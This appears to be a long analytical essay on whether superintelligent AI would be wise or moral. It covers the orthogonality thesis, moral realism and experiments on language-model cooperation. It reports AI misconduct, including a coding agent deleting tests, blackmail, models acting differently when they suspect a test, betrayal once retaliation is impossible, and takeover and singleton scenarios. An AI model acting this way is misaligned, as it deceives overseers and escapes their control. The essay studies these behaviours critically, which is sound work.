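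The reply is weaker when it assumes that an AI would have one clear, fixed final goal. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why the paperclip maximiser could not realise that some other goal was better. Häggström answered that if it did, its goal had always been something like "make paperclips until you find a worthier goal", not to maximise paperclips. He later admitted that this answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that stable goals of the paperclip kind are possible.

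A superintelligence might be more like a person, with many half-formed, conflicting wishes. Thinking about those wishes could then change what it wanted. But a person torn between work and family may choose either, and an AI torn between helping people and gaining power could too.

Häggström credits the researcher Stuart Armstrong with the idea of picturing an AI's goals as moving through a space of possible goals as it reflects. If the orthogonality thesis is right, the goals could settle almost anywhere. If there is one true morality that every intelligent mind comes to follow, they always settle in the same place. There could also be a moderate number of resting points, some good for people and others terrible. Developers would then have to start the AI close enough to a good resting point, but would not have to get its goals exactly right. This third possibility is consistent with Müller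 and Cannon's view that reflection matters, but it does not guarantee that reflection would keep people safe.

### The route through moral truth

Reflection would always lead to the same moral conclusions if there were moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent mind would discover and obey. Sekatskaya compares such truths to mathematics, where a person, an AI and an alien can all check the same proof and agree on the result. If morality is similar, she sees a "decent chance" that people and AIs would agree about it too.

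This argument works only if moral truths exist independently of anyone's opinion (moral realism), a superintelligence can find them, and knowing them motivates it to act on them (moral internalism). Häggström calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order".

Philosophers disagree about whether moral truths exist. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, 65 per cent of specialists in the nature of morality accepted or leaned towards moral realism, the view that they do. The comparison with mathematics also has a weakness, because no method for settling moral disputes is as widely accepted as the method mathematicians use to check proofs. A superintelligence might find such a method, but that is a further assumption.

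If there are moral truths, an AI might be brilliant at planning and still miss them. Bostrom suggests that it could lack some special faculty needed to understand them fully. *The domain of orthogonality* replies that an AI that wanted to turn people into paperclips would first have to outwit them. It argues that to predict what people would do, the AI would have to learn the morals that guide them, and that if those morals were true and motivating, the AI would be moved to spare people.

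However, to predict people an AI needs to know what they believe is right, which may differ from what is right. A historian can predict how a medieval inquisitor would treat a heretic without finding out whether heresy is wrong. *The domain of orthogonality* itself mentions other ways the argument could fail. Half-conscious knowledge of moral truths might not motivate an AI, and an AI would not need to predict people if they noticed its plan too late to stop it, or if it was so powerful that nothing they did could affect it. An AI that had already become a singleton might be that powerful.

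The step from knowing to wanting is the least secure. Sekatskaya points out that nobody can break a law of physics, but people break moral laws all the time. A person can therefore recognise an obligation and still ignore it. Many internalists accept this, and say only that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or thinking rationally. Others add that stronger desires can outweigh the motive. Neither version guarantees that a machine that recognises an obligation will act on it.

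A stricter version of internalism says that anyone who sincerely judges an action to be right must have some motivation to do it. Dung argues that even this gives no reassurance, because it is a claim about what counts as a sincere moral judgement. Suppose a machine says that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips. Strict internalists would accept that this could happen, but would say that the machine was not making a moral judgement. For internalism to offer any protection, one would have to show that understanding morality causes a mind to care, and no definition of "moral judgement" can show that.

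In the same survey, 41 per cent of the specialists accepted or leaned towards internalism. If their views on the two questions were unrelated, about 27 per cent would hold both realism and internalism. The true share is probably lower, since Dung notes that realists are more likely than others to reject internalism. Even specialists who believe in moral truths, then, often doubt that such truths would motivate a mind that did not already care, though a survey cannot settle whether they are right.

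Häggström is sceptical of the Tall Order but does not rule it out. He treats it as a reason to lower the estimated risk from AI, but not to zero. Suppose someone puts the risk at 10 per cent if the Tall Order is false, and gives the Tall Order a 20 per cent chance of being true. Even if a moral superintelligence would be completely safe, the overall risk is 8 per cent.

### When morality does not favour people

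A moral superintelligence might not be completely safe. Häggström recalls a passage in which Bostrom supposes that the true morality is to maximize pleasure. A superintelligence that followed it would turn all the matter it could reach into "hedonium", the arrangement of matter that produces the most pleasure per kilogram per second. Human brains are very unlikely to be that arrangement, so the superintelligence would destroy people to make hedonium.

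Bostrom suggested a compromise in which people would keep the Milky Way while about a hundred billion other galaxies would become hedonium. But a superintelligence that took this morality literally would count even that one galaxy as a waste, much as a superintelligence that wanted energy might refuse to spare the Earth's share of sunlight. Müller and Cannon also say there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, although they don't endorse this view.

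Less extreme conflicts are possible too. Sekatskaya argues that an AI that found that its instructions contradicted morality would have a duty to disobey. For example, it might reject any rules that treated it as a mere tool. A mind that knew much more about morality than we do might object to much of what we ask of it, though people who hope that moral truth will make AI safe usually imagine it agreeing with them.

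Even an AI that cared about people might not leave them in charge. If it believed it could prevent wars and cure diseases by taking control, its concern for people could be its reason to do so. Premise 5 is only that intelligence would not give the AI a concern for others that stops it from taking over. That could be true even of an AI that loved humanity, unless it also valued people's right to run their own lives.

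### Heylighen on relevance and human text

The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) that no intelligence can function in practice without values, because it needs them to decide what to pay attention to.

He starts with the frame problem, which in its broadest form is the difficulty of deciding what is relevant when almost anything might be. He estimates that a chess player has about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, which gives 30⁶⁰, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸, possible games. That is more than the number of particles in the universe, and the real world is much less orderly than a chessboard. A mind that tried to examine every possibility before judging any of them would never act. Animals avoid this because evolution has given them shortcuts. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry that might be poisonous.

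Heylighen thinks language models avoid the problem by learning from human writing which continuations are plausible. Since most authors write what their readers will find acceptable, the models absorb human values along with human knowledge. Asked to complete "Killing innocent people is", a model will almost certainly choose a word such as "wrong" or "evil". He concludes that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to these systems. A language model designing a paperclip factory would never suggest feeding it human flesh, because nothing in its training would make that a plausible continuation.

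He adds that developers could not fix this "problem" by forcing an AI to maximise one thing, because the AI would be less flexible and would face the frame problem again. To remove every obstacle to making paperclips, it would have to plan for hurricanes, termites, rust, software bugs and endless other things, as well as for every human being.

Heylighen's calculation shows that a mind needs some way to ignore most possibilities, but that need not involve caring about anyone. AlphaZero faces the same enormous number of chess games, and it learned which moves are worth considering by playing against itself, with winning as its only goal. Heylighen could fairly reply that chess is a small, closed world. But even outside such a world, a burglar can judge what is relevant in a house without caring about the people who live there. Heylighen uses "values" to mean both a sense of what matters for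 the task and a concern for what is right, and the frame problem shows only that an intelligent system needs the first.

The endless list of obstacles is not a serious difficulty either, because a paperclip maximiser would only have to remove enough of the important ones. Cortés, for example, set out to conquer Mexico without a plan for every possible disaster.

The argument about human text is stronger because it concerns the AI that people are building. If developers start with human writing, the resulting goals are not random draws from all possible goals, so a system whose only goal is making paperclips is unlikely. Heylighen's paper is therefore a better argument against pessimistic forecasts than against the orthogonality thesis, which allows for AIs with human values.

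A model trained on human writing learns from plenty of fraud, cruelty and conquest. To predict the next line of a crime novel, it must work out what the murderer would do. Learning these patterns teaches it what people want and what they think is right, but doesn't necessarily make it care about them. Even if it did absorb human values, those include ambition and a love of power, as Cortés's conquest of Mexico shows.

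Heylighen himself describes how an AI might try to keep a user from being fired by looking for incriminating evidence about the user's boss and using it for blackmail. He thinks developers can prevent this with guardrails, meaning extra training that teaches the AI to refuse. If human text reliably made immoral steps too implausible for an AI to consider, the AI would not need these guardrails.

Later training can also change what a model learns from text. Dung observes that developers can use reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for doing well at a task, to make a system excel at almost anything they choose to reward. Some game-playing programs have learned to collect points by going round in circles endlessly instead of playing the game properly. Their skill at something pointless is a small example of the orthogonality thesis. Dung leaves open whether developers could train the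 much broader abilities of a superintelligence using any reward they chose. If only some rewards would work, we could infer something about a superintelligence's goals from its abilities, as Heylighen believes.

Finally, Heylighen argues that AI has no drive to dominate because, unlike animals, it did not evolve by competing for food and mates. That is a good reason not to expect an AI to enjoy power. But according to the argument from instrumental convergence, an AI could still want power as a means to some other goal.

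### The Superwisdom Thesis

*The Superwisdom Thesis* (2025), an online essay, makes the boldest version of the claim, that a superintelligence would inevitably be wise and protect humanity. It describes intelligence as the ability to recognise patterns, including some that are objectively better than others, such as the sphere, which encloses the most volume for its surface area. The essay argues that a system that can improve itself must be able to recognise better designs, and that once it does, it must also examine its own goals. It would then reject destructive goals as inelegant, just as it would reject inefficient code.

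The problem begins with the sphere example, because which shape is better depends on what one is trying to do, even though the geometry is the same for everyone. A sphere holds the most water with the least material, but cooling an engine requires as much surface as possible, so thin metal fins work better. A paperclip maximiser could recognise all these patterns and use them to make better paperclip factories.

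*The Superwisdom Thesis* proposes that things have objective value if they create or sustain complex systems whose parts work well together. It argues that a superintelligence would see that humans are valuable, because living things do this and humans are among the most complex of them. But this standard of value is a moral premise, which a system can't derive from pattern recognition. A doctor can admire how well the smallpox virus works and still want to wipe it out. The essay also calls it incoherent to recognise value without protecting it, which assumes that knowing something is valuable makes a system want to protect it. The argument from moral truth has the same problem.

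Even if a superintelligence did value humanity in this way, many people might not like the result. *The Superwisdom Thesis* claims that eight billion people are too many for human nature to flourish, and predicts that the population will fall. People would live under the superintelligence's protection in "Self-Sustaining Isolated Societies", some of them villages of 500 to 5,000 people. The essay says this change would come partly through falling birth rates and voluntary migration. But an AI that valued humanity only as a beautiful pattern could preserve the pattern with a few thousand people, and would have no obvious reason to care what happened to the rest.

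## Whether wisdom grows with capability

Even if a superintelligence could in principle care nothing for others, more capable systems might still tend to be wiser than less capable ones. There are three main views about this:

1. Wisdom is part of intelligence, so a system with enough intelligence must be wise.
2. Wisdom and capability are independent, so knowing how capable a system is tells us nothing about how wise it is.
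3. Wisdom and capability are correlated, by an amount that depends on how the minds in question come about.

The orthogonality thesis contradicts only the view that wisdom is part of intelligence. Even if a brilliant mind with terrible goals is possible, such minds could be rare.

A correlation in one group may not hold in another. Children with bigger feet tend to read better because feet and reading ability both grow with age, but the correlation almost disappears among adults. Cleverer people may likewise tend to be wiser because the same upbringing and experience develop both qualities. If so, the correlation in people would tell us little about a machine that developers make in a completely different way.

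Even a strong correlation between wisdom and capability might not keep people safe. Suppose one in ten of today's AI systems were wise, compared with six in ten of the systems able to take over the world. Wisdom would be growing quickly with capability, but four in ten of the most dangerous systems would still be unwise.

### Prudence and consideration

Bostrom uses "wise" in a narrow sense when he asks how capable an agent must be to spread through space. *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's discussion of his chapter on the subject, explains his "wise singleton sustainability threshold". A set of abilities passes this threshold if a wise singleton with those abilities could take over much of the accessible universe. Here a "singleton" is an agent that is internally coordinated and has no opponents, and "wise" means patient and alert to existential risks. The threshold seems to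 be low, and human intelligence would already be enough. An agent with no rivals could make up for modest abilities by taking its time and never destroying itself.

A singleton can be wise in this sense without being kind. A paperclip maximiser would qualify if it planned thousands of years ahead and never risked a disaster that might destroy its factories. It would also be more dangerous than a reckless one, because it would make fewer mistakes that people could notice in time.

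In *Architectural Wisdom*, Chang (2026) defines wisdom more broadly. Under this definition, a wise system decides before it acts how far ahead to consider consequences, whose interests to count, and which losses nobody could undo. If it ignores any of these questions, it must record and justify that decision. Bostrom's wise singleton looks far ahead and avoids losses it could not undo, but his definition doesn't require it to count anyone else's interests.

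Wisdom can mean prudence, which is patience and care about irreversible mistakes, or consideration, which is giving weight to the interests of others. Prudence is useful for almost any long-term goal, so we should expect it to grow with capability. Consideration helps an agent reach its goals only when others can help or hurt it, or when their welfare is one of those goals. Smarter systems could therefore become more prudent without becoming more considerate, and prudence would make a hostile system harder to stop.

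### Chang's case for installing wisdom

*The Superwisdom Thesis* claims that a superintelligence would inevitably be wise. Chang considers a more careful version of this claim and names it the "intelligence-completeness thesis". It holds that a truly intelligent agent would look far ahead, think about everyone its actions affect, and avoid irreversible losses, because all of these affect whether it reaches its goals. Chang grants that smarter systems handle such matters better on average, but still rejects the thesis.

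One of Chang's reasons is that intelligence is the ability to find ways to reach a given goal, while wisdom is the ability to judge whether the goal is worth pursuing. Getting better at pursuing a fixed goal will not by itself lead a system to question that goal. This argument depends partly on how intelligence is defined. Müller and Cannon use "intelligence" to include reflection on goals, and they would say that Chang's definition leaves out half of it.

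Chang also argues that if intelligence implied wisdom, the orthogonality thesis would be false, and that the thesis is true. But someone who believes that intelligence implies wisdom will reject the thesis for that reason.

Chang's examples support the distinction less clearly than they seem to. In one, a patient keeps taking painkillers for back pain while the injury causing it gets worse. If the patient wanted lasting health, this was poor planning, and more intelligence would have helped. In another, a coding agent told to clean up a codebase deletes the tests that would have revealed faults. A more capable agent would probably have realised that the owner wanted to keep the tests, but whether it kept them would depend on whether it was trying to do what the owner wanted or only to make the files look tidy.

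The last argument is that language models still flatter users, invent facts and use tools unsafely, even though they have become much more capable. This is good evidence that greater capability does not remove such faults by itself. But Chang does not measure whether the faults have become rarer, and acknowledges that wisdom, unlike intelligence, has no benchmarks and can at best be assessed through case studies.

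Chang concludes that designers must build wisdom into an AI system, because the system will not develop it on its own. Chang proposes a layer of software above the part of the system that pursues goals. This layer would adjust the goals to take account of the long term and of other people, check whether actions were morally acceptable, pass hard cases to humans, and let humans revise the system's values. Chang leaves detailed specifications and tests to later work.

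Such a layer could make an AI safer while people still govern it. But a system that treated the layer as an obstacle would have a reason to remove it, and a dominant system might be able to. For wisdom to last after an AI takes control, the AI's own goals must favor keeping it.

### Reasoning models that kept their points

Wisdom is hard to measure, but researchers can test whether AI models cooperate in games that reward selfishness. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared ordinary language models with "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

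In their public goods game, four players start with 100 points each and choose whether to keep them or put them into a shared project. The project doubles the points it receives and divides them equally among the players. A player who contributes 100 points gets only 50 back from that contribution, so each player does better by keeping the points, whatever the others do. But each finishes with 200 points if all four contribute and 100 if nobody does.

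The prisoner's dilemma is similar, with two players who each choose whether to give the other 100 points, which double when given. In the dictator game, a model decides how many of its 100 points to give to a partner who has none and cannot respond. Each model played each game 100 times. The table shows the results without reasoning, then with it.

| Models compared | Contributed to the public good | Cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma | Average gift in the dictator game |
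|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, then o1 | 96, then 20 | 95, then 16 | 50, then 42 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, then Flash Thinking | 100, then 2 | 96, then 3 | 47, then 30 |
| DeepSeek-V3, then R1 | 23, then 0 | 3, then 0 | 49, then 28 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without then with extended thinking | 99, then 93 | 100, then 96 | 41, then 32 |

Two models from the same company may differ in more than reasoning, so Li and Shirado also varied the amount of reasoning in GPT-4o alone. It contributed 96 per cent of the time when it answered directly, but 33 per cent when it had to write out 15 steps of reasoning first. Asking it to reconsider its first answer cut its contributions by more than half.

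In another experiment, groups of four models played together for ten rounds. Groups of GPT-4o averaged 3,932 points, against 740 for groups of o1. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding on its contributions, and GPT-4o then began to contribute less. Reasoning helped a model earn more than the others in its group, but groups with more reasoning models earned less overall.

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in a longer game. In each of 15 rounds, seven copies of a model received 20 tokens to keep or contribute. They could also join a group whose members could spend tokens to reward or punish one another. The reasoning model o1-mini contributed an average of 5.4 tokens, while the non-reasoning model Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.7. People in the experiment that inspired the study had contributed 18.3.

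Another reasoning model, o3-mini, raised its average contribution from 9.3 tokens at low reasoning effort to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. The high-effort figure comes from a single run, in which nearly 30 per cent of contributions were five tokens or fewer and the average payoff was the lowest of any model's. But the low- and medium-effort figures come from five runs each, and they are evidence against any simple rule that reasoning makes models selfish.

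### Results from newer models

All these models are old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones do not follow a single trend. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers in 38 games. The models were about as good as one another at coordinating and competing, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Which developer made a model was a better predictor of how much it cooperated than its size, reasoning ability or generation.

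Some developers' models became more cooperative over time, and others less. Among OpenAI's small models, the cooperation rate fell from 50.3 per cent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano. Google's rate rose from 8.3 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. Larger models were sometimes more cooperative than smaller ones from the same company. Anthropic's cheaper Haiku models cooperated about 40 per cent of the time and its larger models about 70 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4 per cent of the time, compared with 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano.

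Affonso ran the most advanced models only once against each opponent in each game, so the exact figures for those models are uncertain. Still, if capability alone made models kinder or greedier, the opposite trends at OpenAI and Google would be hard to explain. They fit better with the view that the relationship between capability and greed depends on how developers train their models.

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) appear to have found little of the variety that Affonso found. In four dilemmas played only once, recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Alibaba nearly always chose the selfish option, with or without reasoning. Only the older GPT-4o cooperated more often, about half the time in most of the games. But Tewolde and colleagues had told every model to maximise its own points, so the selfish choices are weak evidence of what the models would do without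 that instruction.

They then changed the rules so that cooperating could be in each player's interest. They scored the results on a scale where 0 is the payoff if everyone is selfish and 1 if everyone cooperates. Under the original rules, the average was 0.07. It rose to 0.59 when the same players met repeatedly, to 0.70 when they could hand their decisions to a mediator, and to 0.80 when they could sign binding contracts. Letting players see how new partners had treated others helped less, with averages of 0.23 and 0.32. The models mostly gave self-interested reasons for cooperating, as one would expect from their instructions.

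### Intelligence and cooperation in people

Intelligent people also seem to be better at cooperating when it pays. In *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019) grouped participants by intelligence test score and had them play repeated games. In the prisoner's dilemma, the groups began with similar rates of cooperation, but the rate rose in the high-scoring groups and fell in the low-scoring ones.

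Intelligence mattered most when players had to give up an immediate gain to avoid a larger loss later. Agreeable and conscientious people also cooperated more at first, but those effects faded. In an earlier working paper, the same economists reported that the difference between the groups vanished when each game was likely to end sooner.

These results are good evidence that intelligence brings prudence. More intelligent players were better at foreseeing how a quarrel would hurt them. The difference disappeared when the game was shorter, which should not have happened if they had simply cared more about their partners.

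de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, found a similar improvement between generations of AI models. They included a "harmony game", in which cooperating is best both for each player and for the group. Older models chose it only about 60 per cent of the time, apparently because some of them misunderstood the game. Newer reasoning models chose it every time. In a prisoner's dilemma of 20 rounds, the newer models cooperated 91 per cent of the time with generous partners and 18 per cent with exploitative ones.

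The reasoning models of 2024 and early 2025 often free-rode even when this made their groups poorer, while many of their successors can sustain profitable cooperation. So the prudent part of wisdom seems to be growing with capability, though the newer models were also trained differently.

### What a move in a game shows about values

The points in these games can't be exchanged for anything, and the partner may not exist. Li and Shirado did not tell the models what to aim for, and said that the best strategy and the chance of meeting again were uncertain, so each model had to infer what the experiment was about. A model that kept its points might have been selfish, or it might have been repeating the standard solution it had learned from economics textbooks, which is to keep them.

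Pure selfishness probably doesn't explain why o1 contributed to the public good only 20 per cent of the time. In the dictator game, a purely selfish player would give its partner nothing, but o1 gave away an average of 42 points out of 100. Perhaps it contributed so rarely to the public good because the public goods game looks more like a problem with a correct answer.

Free-riding shows what some models do when nobody has stated a goal. A company that gave such a model a vague instruction to manage a shared water supply might find it treating the task as a contest. But this is far from wanting to rule anyone, and a model that keeps points for itself in a game may behave quite differently when real people could get hurt.

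Generous moves can mislead too. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) had six copies of a model play a disaster-prevention game. Each copy started with 40 units and could contribute some of them to a fund over ten rounds. If the fund fell short of 120 units, there was a known chance that all the players would lose their remaining units. When that chance was zero, contributing used up a player's units and helped nobody, yet four of the five models still contributed about as much as they did when the risk was real.

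Huynh and colleagues then reworded the game in neutral terms, with no danger to prevent, and told the models that only their own payoff mattered. Claude Haiku 4.5's average payment fell from 20.9 units to 0.3, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's fell from 20.0 to 1.4. In the original game, these models may have paid what looked like a fair share out of habit, without working out whether it would help anyone.

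Play in games has some connection with behaviour elsewhere. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) links the way models play such games to how well they work together on scientific tasks. But members of a scientific team usually want the same result, so teamwork tests skill at cooperating more than concern for people with different interests.

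A better way to learn about values is to change the incentives and see whether the behaviour changes. In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, Perrault and Wilder (2026) put models in a simulated world where each has to earn credits to pay its running costs, and shuts down if it runs out. The models chose between options that divided credits and tasks between themselves and another model. Future partners could see some of these choices but not others.

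OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was more generous with credits when its choices were public, which suggests that it cared partly about its reputation. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 behaved much the same whether or not its choices were public. It usually valued another model's credits as highly as its own, and it would accept being shut down to keep the other running. Perrault and Wilder conclude that most of Claude's cooperation was not a means to something else.

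They also warn that today's models do not have very stable dispositions. GPT-5.6 Sol would often accept being shut down in exchange for a copy of itself receiving 10,000 credits if they called the copy its "continuation", but almost never if they called it a "fork" in an otherwise identical description. If one word can make so much difference, models' kindness in this small simulated world is weak evidence of how they would behave elsewhere.

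### How far trained values spread

If consideration comes mostly from training, it matters whether the values a model learns in one setting carry over to others. Developers cannot train an AI on every situation it will meet, and they cannot train it by actually giving it control of the world.

Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic (May 2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, report encouraging experiments on older Claude models. They trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. The model's own misbehaviour then fell to about zero in a test where it faced fictional dilemmas, although giving advice is a very different task. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs also helped, as did documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow.

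Training on cases that closely resembled the test worked less well, improving the model's score on that test but not its behaviour in separate checks. The model had probably learned what to do in one kind of situation without learning why. This is a good reason to teach principles as well as correct answers.

Jack Lindsey, of Anthropic's interpretability team, was less hopeful overall, writing in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". He said that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that values can spread under the right training, because Lindsey is describing what often happens.

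Greater capability could make it more important whether a model's values carry over to new situations. A chance to take over the world would be about as far from its training as a situation could be. A model that had really learned to care about people could use its intelligence to work out what that required in a new situation. But if a model's skills carried over and its values did not, each gain in capability would give it more opportunities to act without those values.

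### Good conduct without equals

A singleton's subjects could not punish it, leave for a rival or replace it. Nobody has seen an AI in that position, so the nearest evidence comes from experiments where one side cannot retaliate against the other.

The last round of a repeated game is one such case. In the prisoner's dilemma that de Melo and colleagues used, betraying a cooperative partner earns 7 points instead of 5, and in the final round the partner has no chance to retaliate. With generous partners, Claude Sonnet 4.6 always cooperated in that round and GPT-5.2 always betrayed them. Gemini 3 always cooperated with partners who had a good reputation. With partners who had a bad one, it cooperated more often when their facial expressions seemed friendly.

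Affonso found an even sharper change in Gemini 3 Pro, which cooperated in more than half its games through the ninth round of ten and in none of them in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 per cent of the time in the last round, compared with 10 to 20 per cent for people in similar experiments. An observer of only the first nine rounds would have seen both models cooperate often, but could not have known that Gemini would stop as soon as betrayal became safe. So we can't reliably predict from an AI's good conduct among equals that it would behave well if it had none.

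The Claude results show that an AI can keep cooperating when it has nothing to gain. But that cooperation depended heavily on how its opponent behaved. Opus 4.6 cooperated 93 per cent of the time after its opponent had cooperated and less than 5 per cent after its opponent had not. Returning like for like is sensible between equals, but if a ruler that nobody could resist did the same, anyone who disobeyed could be treated terribly.

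Fable 5.1's generosity also had a limit. It was more willing to let the other model shut down when Perrault and Wilder described that model as spending its spare credits on video games. People spend much of their time and energy on things a superintelligence might consider equally unproductive.

Models may also treat partners better when those partners resemble them. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports that telling a model its partner is similar can make it more cooperative. In one game, where two players do best by taking a risk together, low similarity scores steered models towards the safe option. A dominant AI would resemble people less than it resembles its own copies, so treating its copies well would be poor evidence of how it would treat people.

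Capable models may also recognise when they are being tested. Perrault and Wilder found that in 19 per cent of its ordinary responses, the Chinese model GLM 5.3 mentioned that it might be in a test or simulation. They treat such figures as minimums, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. A model that behaves well because it thinks researchers are watching may behave differently once it has power that nobody can take back.

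The system that gets ahead may not be a typical one either. In Li and Shirado's mixed groups, the free-riding o1 earned more than its generous partners. Huynh and colleagues simulated models that copied their highest-earning neighbour. In a population of six, this favoured the model that contributed least compared with its partners, but in a population of 30 it favoured one that contributed exactly its fair share when the danger was moderate or high. A race among a handful of leading AIs looks more like the small population, though developers choose their models for many reasons besides success against rivals.

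An AI with good values might foresee that power could change it, and bind itself before it gained control. Chang gives the example of Odysseus, who had himself tied to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. The plan worked because his crew, with wax in their ears, refused to untie him when he begged. An AI that could overrule everyone who might hold it to its promise would keep that promise only as long as it wanted to.
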